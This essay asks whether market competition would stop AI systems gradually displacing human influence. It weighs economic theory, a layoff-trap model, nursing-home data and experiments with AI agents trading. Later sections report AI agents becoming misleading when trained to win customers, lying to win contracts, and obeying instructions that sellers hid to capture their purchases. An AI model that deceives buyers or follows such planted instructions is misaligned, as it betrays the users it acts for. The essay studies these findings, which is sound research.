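# Would market competition correct gradual disempowerment?

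## The gradual disempowerment argument and the market objection

Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and states as AI systems gradually replace people in them. Six researchers, including Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, proposed the idea in January 2025. Much of the earlier writing on catastrophic risk from AI dealt with takeover, in which a system deceives its makers or seizes power. In *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, the conference version of their paper, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how a similar outcome could come about without a takeover. The idea has since reached a general audience. In October 2026, the CBS News piece *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* quoted a researcher who called it "a civilization-scale problem".

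One reply from economics, the market objection, is that organizations that stop serving people should lose their customers, investors and staff, and then fail. This relies on market selection, the process by which firms that earn more than they spend grow while firms that do not shrink or close. The usual answer is that market selection rewards efficiency, meaning the amount of output that buyers will pay for, per unit of cost, whoever or whatever the buyers are. Efficiency can differ from human benefit, which is what people want and would endorse if they knew the consequences. On this view, efficiency and human benefit have roughly matched only because organizations needed people.

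### From human work to human influence

The argument starts from the claim that economies and governments serve human interests fairly well today. The career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours cites growth in population, wealth and life expectancy in its problem profile *Gradual disempowerment*, but grants that the same systems also produce wars and pollution. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with the paper's conclusion. However, he writes in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that our systems are often terrible at satisfying human preferences and get by because there is so much surplus to waste.

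Kulveit and colleagues trace this rough fit to two sources. Explicit alignment is deliberate steering by people, through voting, boycotts and consumer choice. Implicit alignment is the regard institutions have for people because the institutions need human work and thought to function. A supermarket chain is subject to explicit alignment because its shoppers can go elsewhere. It is also subject to implicit alignment because it depends on drivers, buyers and shelf-stackers who have to be healthy, housed and willing to turn up. Both the chain and the state that taxes it therefore have a stake in these workers' welfare, even without a vote. Implicit alignment is easy to overlook because every modern society has had it.

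Two figures in the paper indicate roughly how much the US economy depends on people. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of gross domestic product, and labor receives about 60% of income. The percentages overlap because households spend much of what they earn as wages.

Labor's share of US income has fallen, although Kulveit and colleagues treat the labor share as stable. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026), a macroeconomic study of rapid AI adoption, reports that the official US series is down about 19% (not 19 percentage points) from its 1960 peak. The study attributes the decline first to globalization and automation, and later to the rise of very large "superstar" firms. This is not disempowerment in Kulveit and colleagues' sense, because the income that moved from workers to shareholders was still received and spent by people. But competition did not restore labor's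 old share over six decades, so anyone who expects markets to protect human earnings needs to explain why the next decades would differ.

The argument's next step is that if AI systems do most work better and more cheaply than people, employers stop needing human workers, and implicit alignment weakens with every job lost. Explicit alignment weakens too, because people without wages have less money to spend or withhold. The quantity to watch is the human share of spending, which is the fraction of all purchases decided by people or by agents that faithfully act for them. This share could fall even while total sales boom, if automated firms mostly trade with each other.

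Where a system already rewards something harmful, AI may pursue the reward harder than human staff would. 80,000 Hours gives the example of a media company that uses AI to make more and more addictive content.

Losses in one domain then spread to others. Companies that profit from replacing people can spend some of the profit to turn policy and public opinion toward more replacement. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to represent citizens whose labor it no longer taxes. Duvenaud made this point about states in an August 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin: "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." Mowshowitz doubts that taxation matters so much. He puts more weight on people's ability to refuse to do things, including work, and on their ability to rebel, which he also expects to fade.

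### Why firms that keep strict human oversight lose

None of this requires anyone to want the result. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that maintain strict human oversight to fall behind companies that let AI systems decide, because the systems will make better and faster decisions. Suppose two freight brokers use the same software to produce quotes. One sends each quote immediately, and the other has a manager approve it first. If the manager seldom improves a quote, the second broker pays a salary and loses time for little benefit. Its clients move to the first broker, so it has to drop the check or shrink. According to the plain-language summary of *Position*, decision-makers at every level who resist this kind of pressure eventually give way to those who do not.

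80,000 Hours describes how gradual disempowerment might feel to the people involved. A financial firm deploys AI trading systems that beat human traders. The firm sees this as success rather than a loss of power, and its competitors copy it. Some years later, a corporate board tries to change direction against the advice of its AI systems, and the share price plummets because the systems had the better strategy. This matters for the market objection because the investors who sell may well be people looking after their own savings, and by freely selling their shares they punish the board for taking back control.

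The freight example works only if oversight costs more than it saves. Where a human check catches expensive mistakes, competition favors the firm that keeps it. The prediction therefore depends on AI systems becoming reliable enough that whoever pays for the check considers it a waste. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson accepts that people will end up doing almost none of the work or the deciding. He thinks this could be good for them if the systems are well aligned, since humans are often selfish and incompetent decision-makers. But he disputes how strong the pressure is towards decisions that hurt people. When he tries to think of concrete cases, such as an economy that stops growing food, he does not find the incentives strong. The original gradual disempowerment paper offers few such cases for him to assess, because it argues mostly in general terms.

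How bad the end state is depends on whether disempowerment is relative, where people stay comfortable but lose influence, or absolute, where they can no longer secure basic needs. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes relative disempowerment using an economic growth model. Once AI can broadly substitute for human thinking in this model, physical capital such as robots and computing hardware becomes the bottleneck on growth. If AI systems respect human property rights, a human economy and an AI-run economy may then accumulate capital side by side. The human economy can keep growing while its share of the total gradually shrinks toward zero.

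A hypothetical example illustrates the distinction. Suppose people own 99% of all capital and automated entities own 1%, and that people's capital grows by 3% a year while the automated entities' capital grows by 15%. After about 42 years, each group owns half, and people are more than three times as rich as they were at the start. After another 42 years, people own about 1% of all capital, even though they are richer than before.

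Duvenaud thinks the comfortable phase might last a long time. He sees the danger coming later, when land or energy limits growth and people have to bid against machines for it. Policymakers could then see an acre that keeps one family in luxury as a scandalous waste. In that case, relative disempowerment would already have removed the influence people needed to prevent absolute disempowerment.

### The market objection in premises

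The market objection has no standard statement. Kulveit and colleagues give it no separate heading in the long version of their paper, and it is not among the four counterarguments that 80,000 Hours lists (AI will help solve the problem, the harm will fall short of catastrophe, no good solutions exist, the outcome might be acceptable). The version that follows combines points from several authors.

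1. Organizations depend on customers, investors and suppliers, including the workers who supply labor.
2. These customers, investors and suppliers are people, or act for people.
3. They leave organizations that fail them.
4. Organizations that enough of them leave will close.

If all four hold, organizations that stop serving human interests disappear, and no one has to plan it.

Davidson comes closest to making this argument explicitly. He writes that AI systems may produce most culture, but people with money will still choose what to consume. Those who fall for exploitative products will visibly do badly and lose status, and others will copy those who flourish. He argues that people will also avoid AI systems whose culture, though made for other AI systems, has bad effects on people, provided they can see those effects. His argument requires that people keep their wealth, which he expects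 by default because they own the capital, and that AI is aligned well enough to tell them the truth. He also expects a small fraction of humanity to hold that wealth. A market that served only a few thousand owners would satisfy every premise on the list and still leave nearly everyone else without influence.

Kulveit and colleagues accept that a version of the objection held in the past. In their account, societal systems that failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed. A kingdom that let its peasants starve, for example, lost the people who farmed its land and fought in its army. Mowshowitz says much the same of the present, writing that people get to change or replace systems that fail them badly enough. Both sides therefore agree that such a check has existed, but they disagree about whether it survives once organizations no longer need people.

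The market objection depends most on the premise that a firm's customers, investors and suppliers are people. The other three premises can remain true without it. A firm that buys from and sells to automated firms, and finances itself out of its own profits, still depends on its trading partners and closes if they leave. Market selection still works in that case, but it no longer protects people, because the firm loses nothing by failing them.

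Companies can gain from neglecting people even while people still account for some of their sales. A company that gets 70 of every 100 dollars in sales from people would be ruined by losing them. But if only 5 of those dollars come from people, and neglecting them cuts costs by 8, the company is better off without them. The idea that people leave what fails them has a separate weakness. People judge by what they notice and can afford, and someone who lives downwind of a factory but buys nothing from it has no purchases to withdraw. Both problems predate AI, but the first grows as the human share of spending falls.

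### Cowen's case and the question of collusion

The economist Tyler Cowen made a related case in February 2025 in *Gradual Empowerment?*, a short post on Marginal Revolution, the blog he co-writes. He called the paper "one of the smarter arguments I have seen" but was "very far from convinced". He asked when humans were ever in control. He also took the cloning of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, for very little money as a sign that AI will be decentralized, with plenty of human ownership. His main argument is that a lone person has almost no bargaining power against a society united against him, with or without AI, yet societies hardly ever strip a lone person of what he has because people don't collude enough to do it. Cowen sees no reason why AI systems would manage such collusion, least of all across the divide between China and the United States, and he expects "checks and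 balances forever".

Cowen's argument relies on rivalry among the strong to stop them from ganging up on the weak, whereas the market objection relies on people leaving organizations that serve them badly, so that those organizations fail. Both arguments depend on dispersed competition to protect people who have little power of their own.

Mowshowitz replied to the post point by point. He observes that the paper never uses the word "collusion", and the mechanism does not require any. Each firm, government or individual hands over a little more control to AI because doing so benefits it, given what the others are doing. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on human authority to override AI systems, also interprets Kulveit and colleagues as describing competitive selection among many systems, with no agent intending the outcome. On whether humans were ever in control, Mowshowitz grants that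 no single body was, but he argues that human preferences still shaped events because anyone who wanted power needed human cooperation to get it.

This reply succeeds on collusion, and it can go further. Like the members of a cartel, firms that wanted to keep people in charge at some cost to themselves would have to agree not to defect, and each would gain by breaking the agreement. If collusion is as rare and fragile as Cowen believes, then agreements to preserve human control should be too, and his premise supports the paper's argument. Davidson gives the best reason to resist this conclusion. He counts only a few leading states and not many large AI companies, and a few parties that deal with each other repeatedly can sustain cooperation. Governments can also regulate firms, so the firms don't have to trust each other.

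Cowen's remark about ownership is harder to dismiss. Mowshowitz answers that owners will let their systems act alone because supervised systems lose, and that many AI systems will soon have no human controller in any useful sense. But Davidson points out that owners can stop supervising and still collect the profits, so pressure to give up oversight does not by itself force them to give up property. When Wiblin asked why ownership would not be strong protection, Duvenaud said that people might plausibly go on collecting some small rent forever, and that he had no "slam-dunk story" for why they would not.

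## What economic theory says competition selects for

Economists developed the idea of market selection around 1950 to defend modeling every firm as if it maximized profit, even though real managers guess, imitate each other and follow habits. They argued that how managers decide hardly matters, because competition removes the firms that decide badly. The market objection depends on the same mechanism and on a further claim, that the surviving firms will be good for people.

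### Which firms survive

Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, imagined thousands of travelers leaving Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which has gasoline stations. Anyone who knows where the stations are can predict which road will still have traffic later, even though no traveler planned the route. Similarly, firms that make a profit survive, whether through skill or luck, and firms that lose money disappear. A firm only has to do better than its actual competitors, not make the highest possible profit, so an industry of mediocre firms can survive.

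In one of Alchian's examples, wages rise and every businessman says he has not adjusted his workforce. Firms that already used less labor relative to capital now have lower costs than the rest, so they are more likely to survive, and the average firm ends up using less labor. Cheap AI could reduce an economy's use of human workers in the same way, even if no employer decided to replace anyone.

Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that a business prospers and expands whenever it happens to act as an informed business maximizing its returns would (quoted in Blume and Easley 2002, *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*). Otherwise it loses resources and survives only if outsiders supply more. Friedman concluded that economists can usually assume that businesses maximize returns. Alchian's claim is more modest, since selection can only choose among the kinds of firms that exist.

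In *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm*, Sidney Winter (1964) looked for the conditions under which an evolutionary process would produce profit-maximizing behavior, as Friedman had concluded it would. Hodgson (1994) returned to Winter's critique in *Optimisation and Evolution* and remarked that it was less well known than Friedman's article. In later work with Richard Nelson, Winter pointed out that the most profitable way to run a firm may change with market conditions. For example, a retailer that keeps no spare stock may have the lowest costs in calm years and be the first to fail when deliveries stop.

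Blume and Easley turned this worry into a mathematical model. Each capitalist in it owns one firm and pays for the firm's inputs out of its past earnings. Under reasonable conditions, firms that maximize profit drive out those that don't. But the surviving firms' growth changes prices, which in turn affects which firms are most profitable. If prices react strongly enough, the economy may cycle forever instead of settling down, and in one example it produces less than its resources allow. Blume and Easley add in a later survey, *Market Competition and Selection* (2007), that inefficient firms can sometimes drive out efficient ones.

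These results come from constructed examples and don't show how often the same thing happens in real markets, so they weaken the market objection only to a limited extent. A bigger problem is that even when the model does settle down, the outcome is guaranteed only to be Pareto optimal, meaning that no change could make one person better off without making another worse off. Workers in the model can spend only what their inputs sell for. If machines drove the price of labor close to zero, workers could buy almost nothing, and the outcome could still be Pareto optimal because helping them would make the owners worse off.

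### From survival to efficiency

A firm survives if its revenue covers its costs, so the way it treats people affects its survival only through one of those two figures. People affect revenue when they buy, and costs when they work, lend money, supply materials or make the firm pay for damage. If a firm helps or harms people in a way that changes neither revenue nor costs, market selection does not reward or penalize the firm for it. Selection therefore rewards efficiency, and rewards benefiting people only when doing so is also efficient.

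An example from an online discussion of the gradual disempowerment paper shows how competition can favor a company that employs no people. Two companies each spend $10,000 a month on labor. One employs a person for $5,000 and five AI workers for $1,000 each. The other employs ten AI workers at the same rate. If every worker produces one unit a month, the mixed company makes six units and the all-AI company makes ten. At $1,100 per unit, the all-AI company earns a profit of $1,000 a month, while the mixed company loses $3,400. Investors will prefer the all-AI company, which can then expand and cut its price further.

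Customers gain from the lower price, and the person who loses the job is worse off. This can happen without any customer wanting it or knowing about it. The example assumes that a person produces no more than an AI worker. To earn a $5,000 salary, the employee would have to add as much output as five AI workers, perhaps by catching expensive mistakes. The example also leaves out who owns the all-AI company. If people own it and control what it does with its profits, they can lose their jobs without losing their income.

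### When efficiency also serves people

Competition for efficiency serves people well when they hold the spending power and can judge what they buy, prices include the harm done to others, and failing firms close.

Firms respond to what buyers want in proportion to how much those buyers spend. A construction company that gets most of its revenue from automated data center operators will become good at building data centers. It may build very few homes, even if far more people want a home than a data center.

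Buyers also have to be able to tell good products from bad ones. Suppose two companies sell financial advice at the same price, and one spends extra to make sure its advice is sound. If clients can't tell the difference even years later, the careful company has higher costs but doesn't attract more customers, so competition removes it even though it served its clients better. How often buyers miss this kind of harm is an empirical question.

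Even perfectly informed buyers may not care about an externality, which is a harm or benefit to people outside a transaction that its price doesn't reflect. Suppose a factory saves $3 per item by dumping waste that does $10 of damage downstream. It can charge $2 less than a clean competitor and still earn $1 more on each item. A tax of $10 per item would correct this, but a government would have to impose it, because the market would not produce it.

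Friedman's wording allows for an exception to the last condition, since outside money can keep a failing firm alive. Governments and investors sometimes provide it. Blume and Easley find that investors with accurate beliefs eventually take the wealth of those with inaccurate beliefs if markets are complete, meaning roughly that people can trade claims on every possible future event. When markets are incomplete, overoptimistic investors may grow richer and keep funding unprofitable firms. The firms that close are also not always the worst. Blume and Easley's survey describes a model by Dutta and Radner in which firms that maximize expected profit pay out so much to their owners that a run of losses can bankrupt any of them.

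AI could affect all four conditions, sometimes for the better. A trustworthy AI adviser might help people judge products much better than they do now. But better judgment doesn't help people much if they have no money to spend, so the first condition matters most for gradual disempowerment.

### How fast selection works

A calculation with invented numbers shows how the human share of spending can decide which firm wins. Firm A serves people better, and firm B is cheaper. Each round multiplies each firm's market share by a growth factor, its "fitness", then rescales the shares to total 100%. Firm A's fitness is 1 + 0.10h, where h is the human share of spending, and firm B's fitness is always 1.05. Firm A gains market share if h is above 0.5 and loses it if h is below 0.5.

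Suppose people control 30% of spending, so h = 0.3 and firm A's fitness is 1.03. The ratio of B's share to A's then grows by a factor of 1.05/1.03, or about 1.9%, per round. If B starts with 10% of the market, it needs about 114 rounds to reach half. That is more than a century if a round is a year, and less than ten years if it is a month. If people control no spending, B still needs about 45 rounds.

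Research on organizations suggests that selection among real firms can be slow. The *Special Issue Introduction* to a collection of papers on evolutionary theories of strategy describes simulations by Carroll and Harrison in which competition took a very long time to reach a stable pattern. In many cases, weaker strategies survived because they had become established early. The introduction also describes a model by Denrell, Liu and Le Mens in which lasting streaks of luck can cause selection to favor less skilled firms. Large organizations may also survive because their institutional advantages shield them from competition.

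Slow selection gives people time to respond to gradual disempowerment, though it also delays any correction from competition. But Alchian noted that firms also copy whatever seems to have worked for others, so a profitable all-AI company could change an industry well before its rivals went bankrupt.

Timing matters even more if the human share of spending, h, is falling. Suppose that firm A, which serves people, and firm B start with half the market each, and that h starts at 0.7 and falls by 0.01 every round. Firm A's market share rises to about 55% over the first 20 rounds, returns to half by about round 40, and keeps falling after that. Anyone who looked only at market shares during the first 20 rounds would conclude that competition rewards the firm that serves people.

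### The production web

The AI researcher Andrew Critch, and later Critch and the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2023), described an extreme case called the production web, in which automated companies trade mainly with one another. For example, an automated mine might sell metal to a robot maker, which sells robots to a power company, which sells electricity to the other two. Market selection still applies to all three, but none loses a sale if households become poorer.

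A network of companies with no human consumers at the end of its supply chains can still grow, as long as its members reinvest what they earn. Such a network looks pointless by the standard of today's economy, where a mine attracts investment because its metal eventually ends up in something people want, such as a car.

Blume and Easley's model supports this. Which capitalists survive depends on their patience and the return they earn, not on what they enjoy consuming. Suppose two owners each earn 5% a year, and one spends two percentage points of that on living while the other reinvests everything. Their wealth grows by factors of 1.03 and 1.05 a year, the same as the fitness of firms A and B above. The owner who never consumes could therefore go from a tenth of their combined wealth to half in about 114 years, without being any better at business. The owners in the model are people who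 do consume, so applying the result to a company that pays nobody goes beyond the model. Human owners who kept control of such a company could also order it to pay dividends, and the web would then serve at least them.

### The AI layoff trap

The production web scenario assumes that companies have largely stopped selling to people. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models an earlier stage, when companies still need human customers and know it. In its model, a firm that replaces workers with AI keeps all the savings but bears only part of the resulting loss in demand, because the laid-off workers also stop buying from its competitors.

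The model has N identical firms in one sector. Each firm chooses what fraction of its tasks to automate, and each automated task eliminates one worker's job. Suppose a worker costs $100 and AI does the same task for $30, a saving of $70. Laid-off workers recover 30% of their lost wages from new jobs or public support, so each is $70 poorer. Workers spend half of their income on the sector's products, so each layoff reduces the sector's sales by $35. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas use these proportions to illustrate the model, scaled here to a wage of $100.

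Each additional task also costs more to automate. Integrating the next task costs nothing at first, $35 once a firm has automated 35% of its tasks, and $70 at 70%. A firm with no competitors bears the full $35 in sales lost to its layoffs, so it stops at 35%, where the integration cost equals the $35 of savings left after that loss. With seven firms, each bears only $5 of the sales lost to its own layoffs and continues to 65%. The table, calculated from the model's formulas, shows the effect of more competition.

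| Number of firms | Tasks automated | Gain in profit per original job | Worker income per original job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | $6.13 | $75.50 |
| 2 | 52.5% | $4.59 | $63.25 |
| 7 | 65% | $1.63 | $54.50 |
| Very many | 70% | $0 | $51.00 |

In this model, competition makes both sides poorer. With very many firms, the whole gain in profit from automation disappears, even though each firm acts sensibly. A firm that held back on its own would do even worse, because its rivals' layoffs would still reduce its sales and it would not get the savings from automating. Market selection would therefore remove it. A monopolist automates less only to protect its own sales, and the model leaves out the high prices that a real monopolist might charge.

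An agreement among the firms would help in proportion to how many joined. If six of the seven cooperated, those six would automate 40% of their tasks. But each member would gain by leaving, and rivals can't easily see how much another firm has automated. Davidson hopes that a few large companies could sustain cooperation by dealing with each other repeatedly. That would also be harder in this setting because automation is largely irreversible, so retaliation comes too late to undo it.

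Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas test several other forces that might correct the problem. Falling wages make automation less attractive, but they remove the incentive only once human workers cost little more than AI. Free entry by new firms does not help, because it spreads the lost sales across more competitors. More productive AI makes the problem worse, because each firm automates further to take customers from the others and their efforts cancel out. A universal basic income supports demand but does not change any firm's reason to automate. A tax on each automated task does work if it equals the loss that the task imposes on other firms, which is $30 in the seven-firm example.

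The results depend on some strong assumptions. Owners in the basic model spend nothing on the sector's products. If they spent half of their profits there, seven firms would behave like four and automate about 61% of their tasks instead of 65%. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that a model with many sectors would make the problem look worse, because layoffs in one sector reduce sales in the others. But money that owners spend in other sectors is also revenue for firms there, which tends to reduce the problem. Output in the basic model also never falls. Everything still sells at a lower price, so the trap consists of lost income and profit.

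The assumption about laid-off workers matters most, because if they moved into better-paid jobs, automation would add to demand and competing firms would automate too little. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas consider such moves unlikely because workers displaced in the past had large, lasting losses of earnings. They also concede that too few workers had been displaced by March 2026 to produce the pattern they predict, in which profits fall during mass layoffs.

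While people are still the main customers, firms have a selfish reason to accept the tax. If the government returned the revenue to the firms in equal shares, each would earn more than under unrestrained competition. That reason weakens as a sector sells less to workers. If workers bought nothing from it, layoffs would not reduce the seven firms' sales, and 70% automation would also maximize their joint profits. By the model's measure, the trap would be gone, even though each laid-off worker would lose as much as before.

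## Evidence from firms and from AI agents in markets

The market objection holds only if buyers notice when a company harms them and the company loses money as a result. Economists have data on both points from ordinary industries. Since 2025, researchers have also run experiments in which AI agents sell things or buy them on people's behalf.

### Which factories survive

Economists long measured a factory's productivity by its revenue per unit of input, because few records list prices and quantities separately. A bakery can score higher on that measure either by making more bread from the same inputs or by charging more for it. *Reallocation, Firm Turnover and Efficiency* (Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson, 2008) separated these two effects using US manufacturing census data from 1977 to 1997. It studied eleven products that vary little between makers, such as white bread, ready-mixed concrete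 and block ice.

Factories that got more physical output from their inputs tended to charge lower prices. They were more likely to survive, as were factories that faced strong demand. Survival therefore depended on profitability, which both efficiency and demand increase. Earlier studies had mixed the two effects together and so understated both.

Competition helped customers here by favoring efficient factories, which charged lower prices. New factories also charged less than established ones. But a builder can tell whether concrete has set, while buyers in some other industries have much more trouble judging what they get.

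### Private equity in nursing homes

Nursing homes are a hard case for the market objection because patients are often frail or confused, they tend to go to the nearest home, and the government supplies about 75% of the average home's revenue. In *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare*, Gupta, Howell and colleagues (2021) studied what happened when private equity firms, which buy companies to raise their profits and resell them, took over US nursing homes. Their data cover 4.2 million short-stay Medicare patients and about 12,400 for-profit homes between 2000 and 2017. Private equity firms bought 1,674 of those homes.

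After a buyout, nursing homes admitted healthier patients, which lowered their death rates regardless of the care they gave. Gupta and colleagues corrected for this by using the distance between patients and homes. Patients tend to choose a home nearby (the median distance was 4.8 miles), so where they live affects whether they enter a private equity home, whatever their health. With this correction, private equity ownership raised the chance of dying during the stay or in the next 90 days by 11% of the average rate. Without it, the estimated increase was about 2%. An earlier version of the study, *Does Private Equity Investment in Healthcare Benefit Patients?*, put the effect at 10%, or 20,150 additional deaths over twelve years.

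Hours of care from nursing assistants fell by 3%, and the homes' official quality ratings fell too. Earlier research that Gupta and colleagues cite found that patients respond weakly or not at all to such ratings. The homes' net income didn't change, even though their interest payments more than tripled. So buyers mostly missed the harm, and the homes suffered no visible financial penalty for it. Quality fell mainly in homes that got an above-median share of their revenue from Medicare, where patients were least likely to be paying for their own care.

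The same industry also provides evidence that competition can help. Gandhi, Song and Upadrashta, whose work Gupta and colleagues cite, found that private equity buyouts increased nurse availability in competitive local markets and reduced it in concentrated ones. Owners equally intent on profit seem to have staffed their homes better when patients could go elsewhere. Gupta and colleagues also found small benefits for some patients, and they note that private equity has had good effects in other industries. Their result therefore applies to markets where buyers can't judge quality and someone else pays, and shouldn't be extended to ordinary consumer goods such as bread.

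### Models trained to win customers

AI could make quality harder to judge, because a company can train a model on whatever persuades people. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested this with two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each model wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, simulated an audience of 20 people with different biographies and chose between pairs of messages. El and Zou then trained the two smaller models on the winning messages.

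In the version below, the writers also learned to predict what the audience thought of each message. The table shows how often each trained model beat the same model before training, and how often a checking model flagged the trained model's messages as misleading.

| Task | Model | Wins against untrained model | Misleading before training | Misleading after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
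| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

In five of the six cases, the model became more misleading, even though it was instructed to stay truthful. One trained model advertised a watch case as silicone when the product description named no material. Most of the increases in misleading output were small in absolute terms. The paper's abstract pairs a 6.3% rise in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training runs. In the run with the 14% rise, the sales gain was 5.9 percentage points, and misleading pitches rose from about 23 to 26 in every 1,000.

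The table also gives reason to doubt that deception caused the models' success. Qwen's sales pitches became 40% more misleading but hardly sold better, while Llama's posts attracted more engagement with less disinformation. When El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described by age, income and education, misleading sales pitches still increased by 18% on average, and populist rhetoric by 19%. Election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of harmful behavior fell slightly.

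El and Zou also showed pairs of product descriptions to real people, who preferred the trained Llama model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). This nearly matches the simulated result, so the simulated audience predicted first impressions well. But the participants only said which description would make them more likely to buy. Neither they nor the simulated buyers used the products, so they couldn't find that a watch case wasn't silicone, return it and warn others. The market objection relies on those later steps. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might punish fabrications because they know things from outside the conversation.

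In *Evolving Deception* (2026), AI agents bidding for contracts deceived at rates above 84% even when their instructions didn't mention deception. Explicit permission to deceive made them fabricate more but didn't help them win more contracts. But according to a summary in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026), agents that could rewrite their own instructions after each round developed lies about their abilities that did win contracts. That paper's own experiment resembles Alchian's travelers. In one version, the agents came to use less text and give less accurate answers, although nobody had told them how they would be paid.

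When a market doesn't punish dishonest sellers, the marketplace operator can try to do so. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) proposes reputation penalties that an operator could impose on dishonest seller agents. Such a remedy depends on the operator wanting honest sellers, which is more likely if dishonest ones drive away its customers.

### AI agents as shoppers

If people send AI agents to shop for them, competition will reward whatever those agents choose. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft project, simulated a market with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, all represented by AI agents. For example, a customer might want a plate of flautas from a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. An order succeeded only if it met every requirement, and the customer valued a successful order at twice its average price.

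As shopping agents, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result for customers when they received a list of the three best matches. Agents did worse when they had to search for themselves, but the leading models still beat a shopper who picked the cheapest restaurant with the right menu and ignored the seating and music.

When the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, customers' total benefit fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (which ran with minimal reasoning) and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most agents contacted only a few businesses, however many they could see. They also accepted the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time, so a business in such a market gains more by answering quickly than by improving what it sells. Bansal and colleagues describe a 10- to 30-fold advantage for the fastest business, although GPT-4.1 favored the first contractor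 over the third by only 4.5 to 1.

Some businesses in the simulation also cheated, by inventing awards or hiding instructions for the agent to choose them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these attempts. GPT-4o and two small open models often sent every payment to the business that cheated.

All of these models are more than a year old, and the differences between them suggest that better models resist manipulation better. The habit of taking the first offer is more worrying because the strong models had it too. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) points out that biases are far more uniform among AI agents than among people. A seller can therefore learn by trial and error which wording works on nearly all of them, without knowing why. The businesses and customers in the Magentic experiment never learned from earlier sales, so it can't show whether bad sellers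 would eventually have lost business.

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents bought and sold real belongings for 69 Anthropic employees during one week in December 2025. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, with no human approval of individual deals. In parallel markets, Anthropic secretly gave some employees a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and others Claude Opus 4.5. On average, an Opus seller got $2.68 more for the same item and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. The median price was $12.

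Employees with the weaker agent, Haiku, did not notice that they lost about 20% on a typical item. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, people rated Opus deals at 4.05 and Haiku deals at 4.06. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred their Haiku deals. Shoppers who don't know that an agent is costing them money have no reason to replace it. The participants were volunteers trading household clutter, though, and they might have paid more attention to the price of a house.

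### Could AI make buyers stronger?

AI agents might also fix problems that human shoppers have never fixed. In *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?*, Huang and Xiao (2026) simulated 30 car rental markets, each with 200 renters and six sellers. The contracts hid two fees. Renters could avoid one of them by canceling an add-on online before a deadline. The simulated renters read the terms on 82.5% of days, far more often than real people do, yet canceled in time for only 36% of rentals. With an assistant that could cancel for them, the figure rose to 97%.

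Half of the renters got such an assistant. It saved those renters an average of $13.70 a day when sellers couldn't react. Once sellers could react, they raised their daily rates and cut their hidden fees, and the saving fell to $8.70. Renters without an assistant paid about $0.40 more, too little to distinguish from zero.

This supports the market objection, since buyers kept most of their gains and the hidden fees became less common. But sellers could resist by accepting cancellations only by phone, which cut the success rate with an assistant to 13%. Few sellers in the simulation did this. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026) also warns that price changes can offset what people gain from AI shoppers.

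In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Séb Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind but wrote in a personal capacity, offers a more ambitious version of this defense. Krier argues that personal AI agents could let people bargain over externalities, which ordinary shopping leaves out. The idea comes from the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that a polluter and a neighbor could settle their conflict privately if bargaining were easy enough. In practice, thousands of neighbors can't find each other, agree on a price and enforce the deal.

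Krier thinks AI agents could do all of this in moments. If a child on your street has asthma, your agent could announce a high price for diesel trucks to drive past, and each truck's agent would either pay or take another route. If a factory wants to pollute more, the agents of 10,000 residents could form a group and name a single price. To stop residents from demanding absurd sums, Krier suggests that each privately state the least they would accept, and that people who claim a very high value pay a tax on it.

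He concedes that someone has to decide whether the factory starts with a right to pollute or the residents with a right to clean air, and he leaves that choice to democratic politics. He also accepts that courts must enforce the deals, that some risks, such as engineered pandemics, are too serious to put a price on, and that a poor farmer might sell pollution rights cheaply only because he needs the money. His answers to inequality include publicly funded agents, computing credits and equal votes on questions of community values.

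The farmer's problem becomes much larger if people lose their incomes. The factory from the previous section saves $3 per item by dumping waste that does $10 of damage downstream. If bargaining is cheap, the residents could offer it $5 per item to stop, and both sides would gain. But if the residents can afford only $2, the dumping continues. If they instead own a right to clean water, the factory has to buy their consent, and at $10 per item it would rather stop. Cheap bargaining therefore protects people without money only if the law gives them something to sell and someone keeps that law in place.

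Bargaining can also become too easy. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, agree that AI agents could make searching and negotiating much easier. But they note that AI has made job applications so easy to send that many firms now receive several times as many as before. Applicants are acting sensibly when they send more applications, but together they make the market more crowded for everyone.

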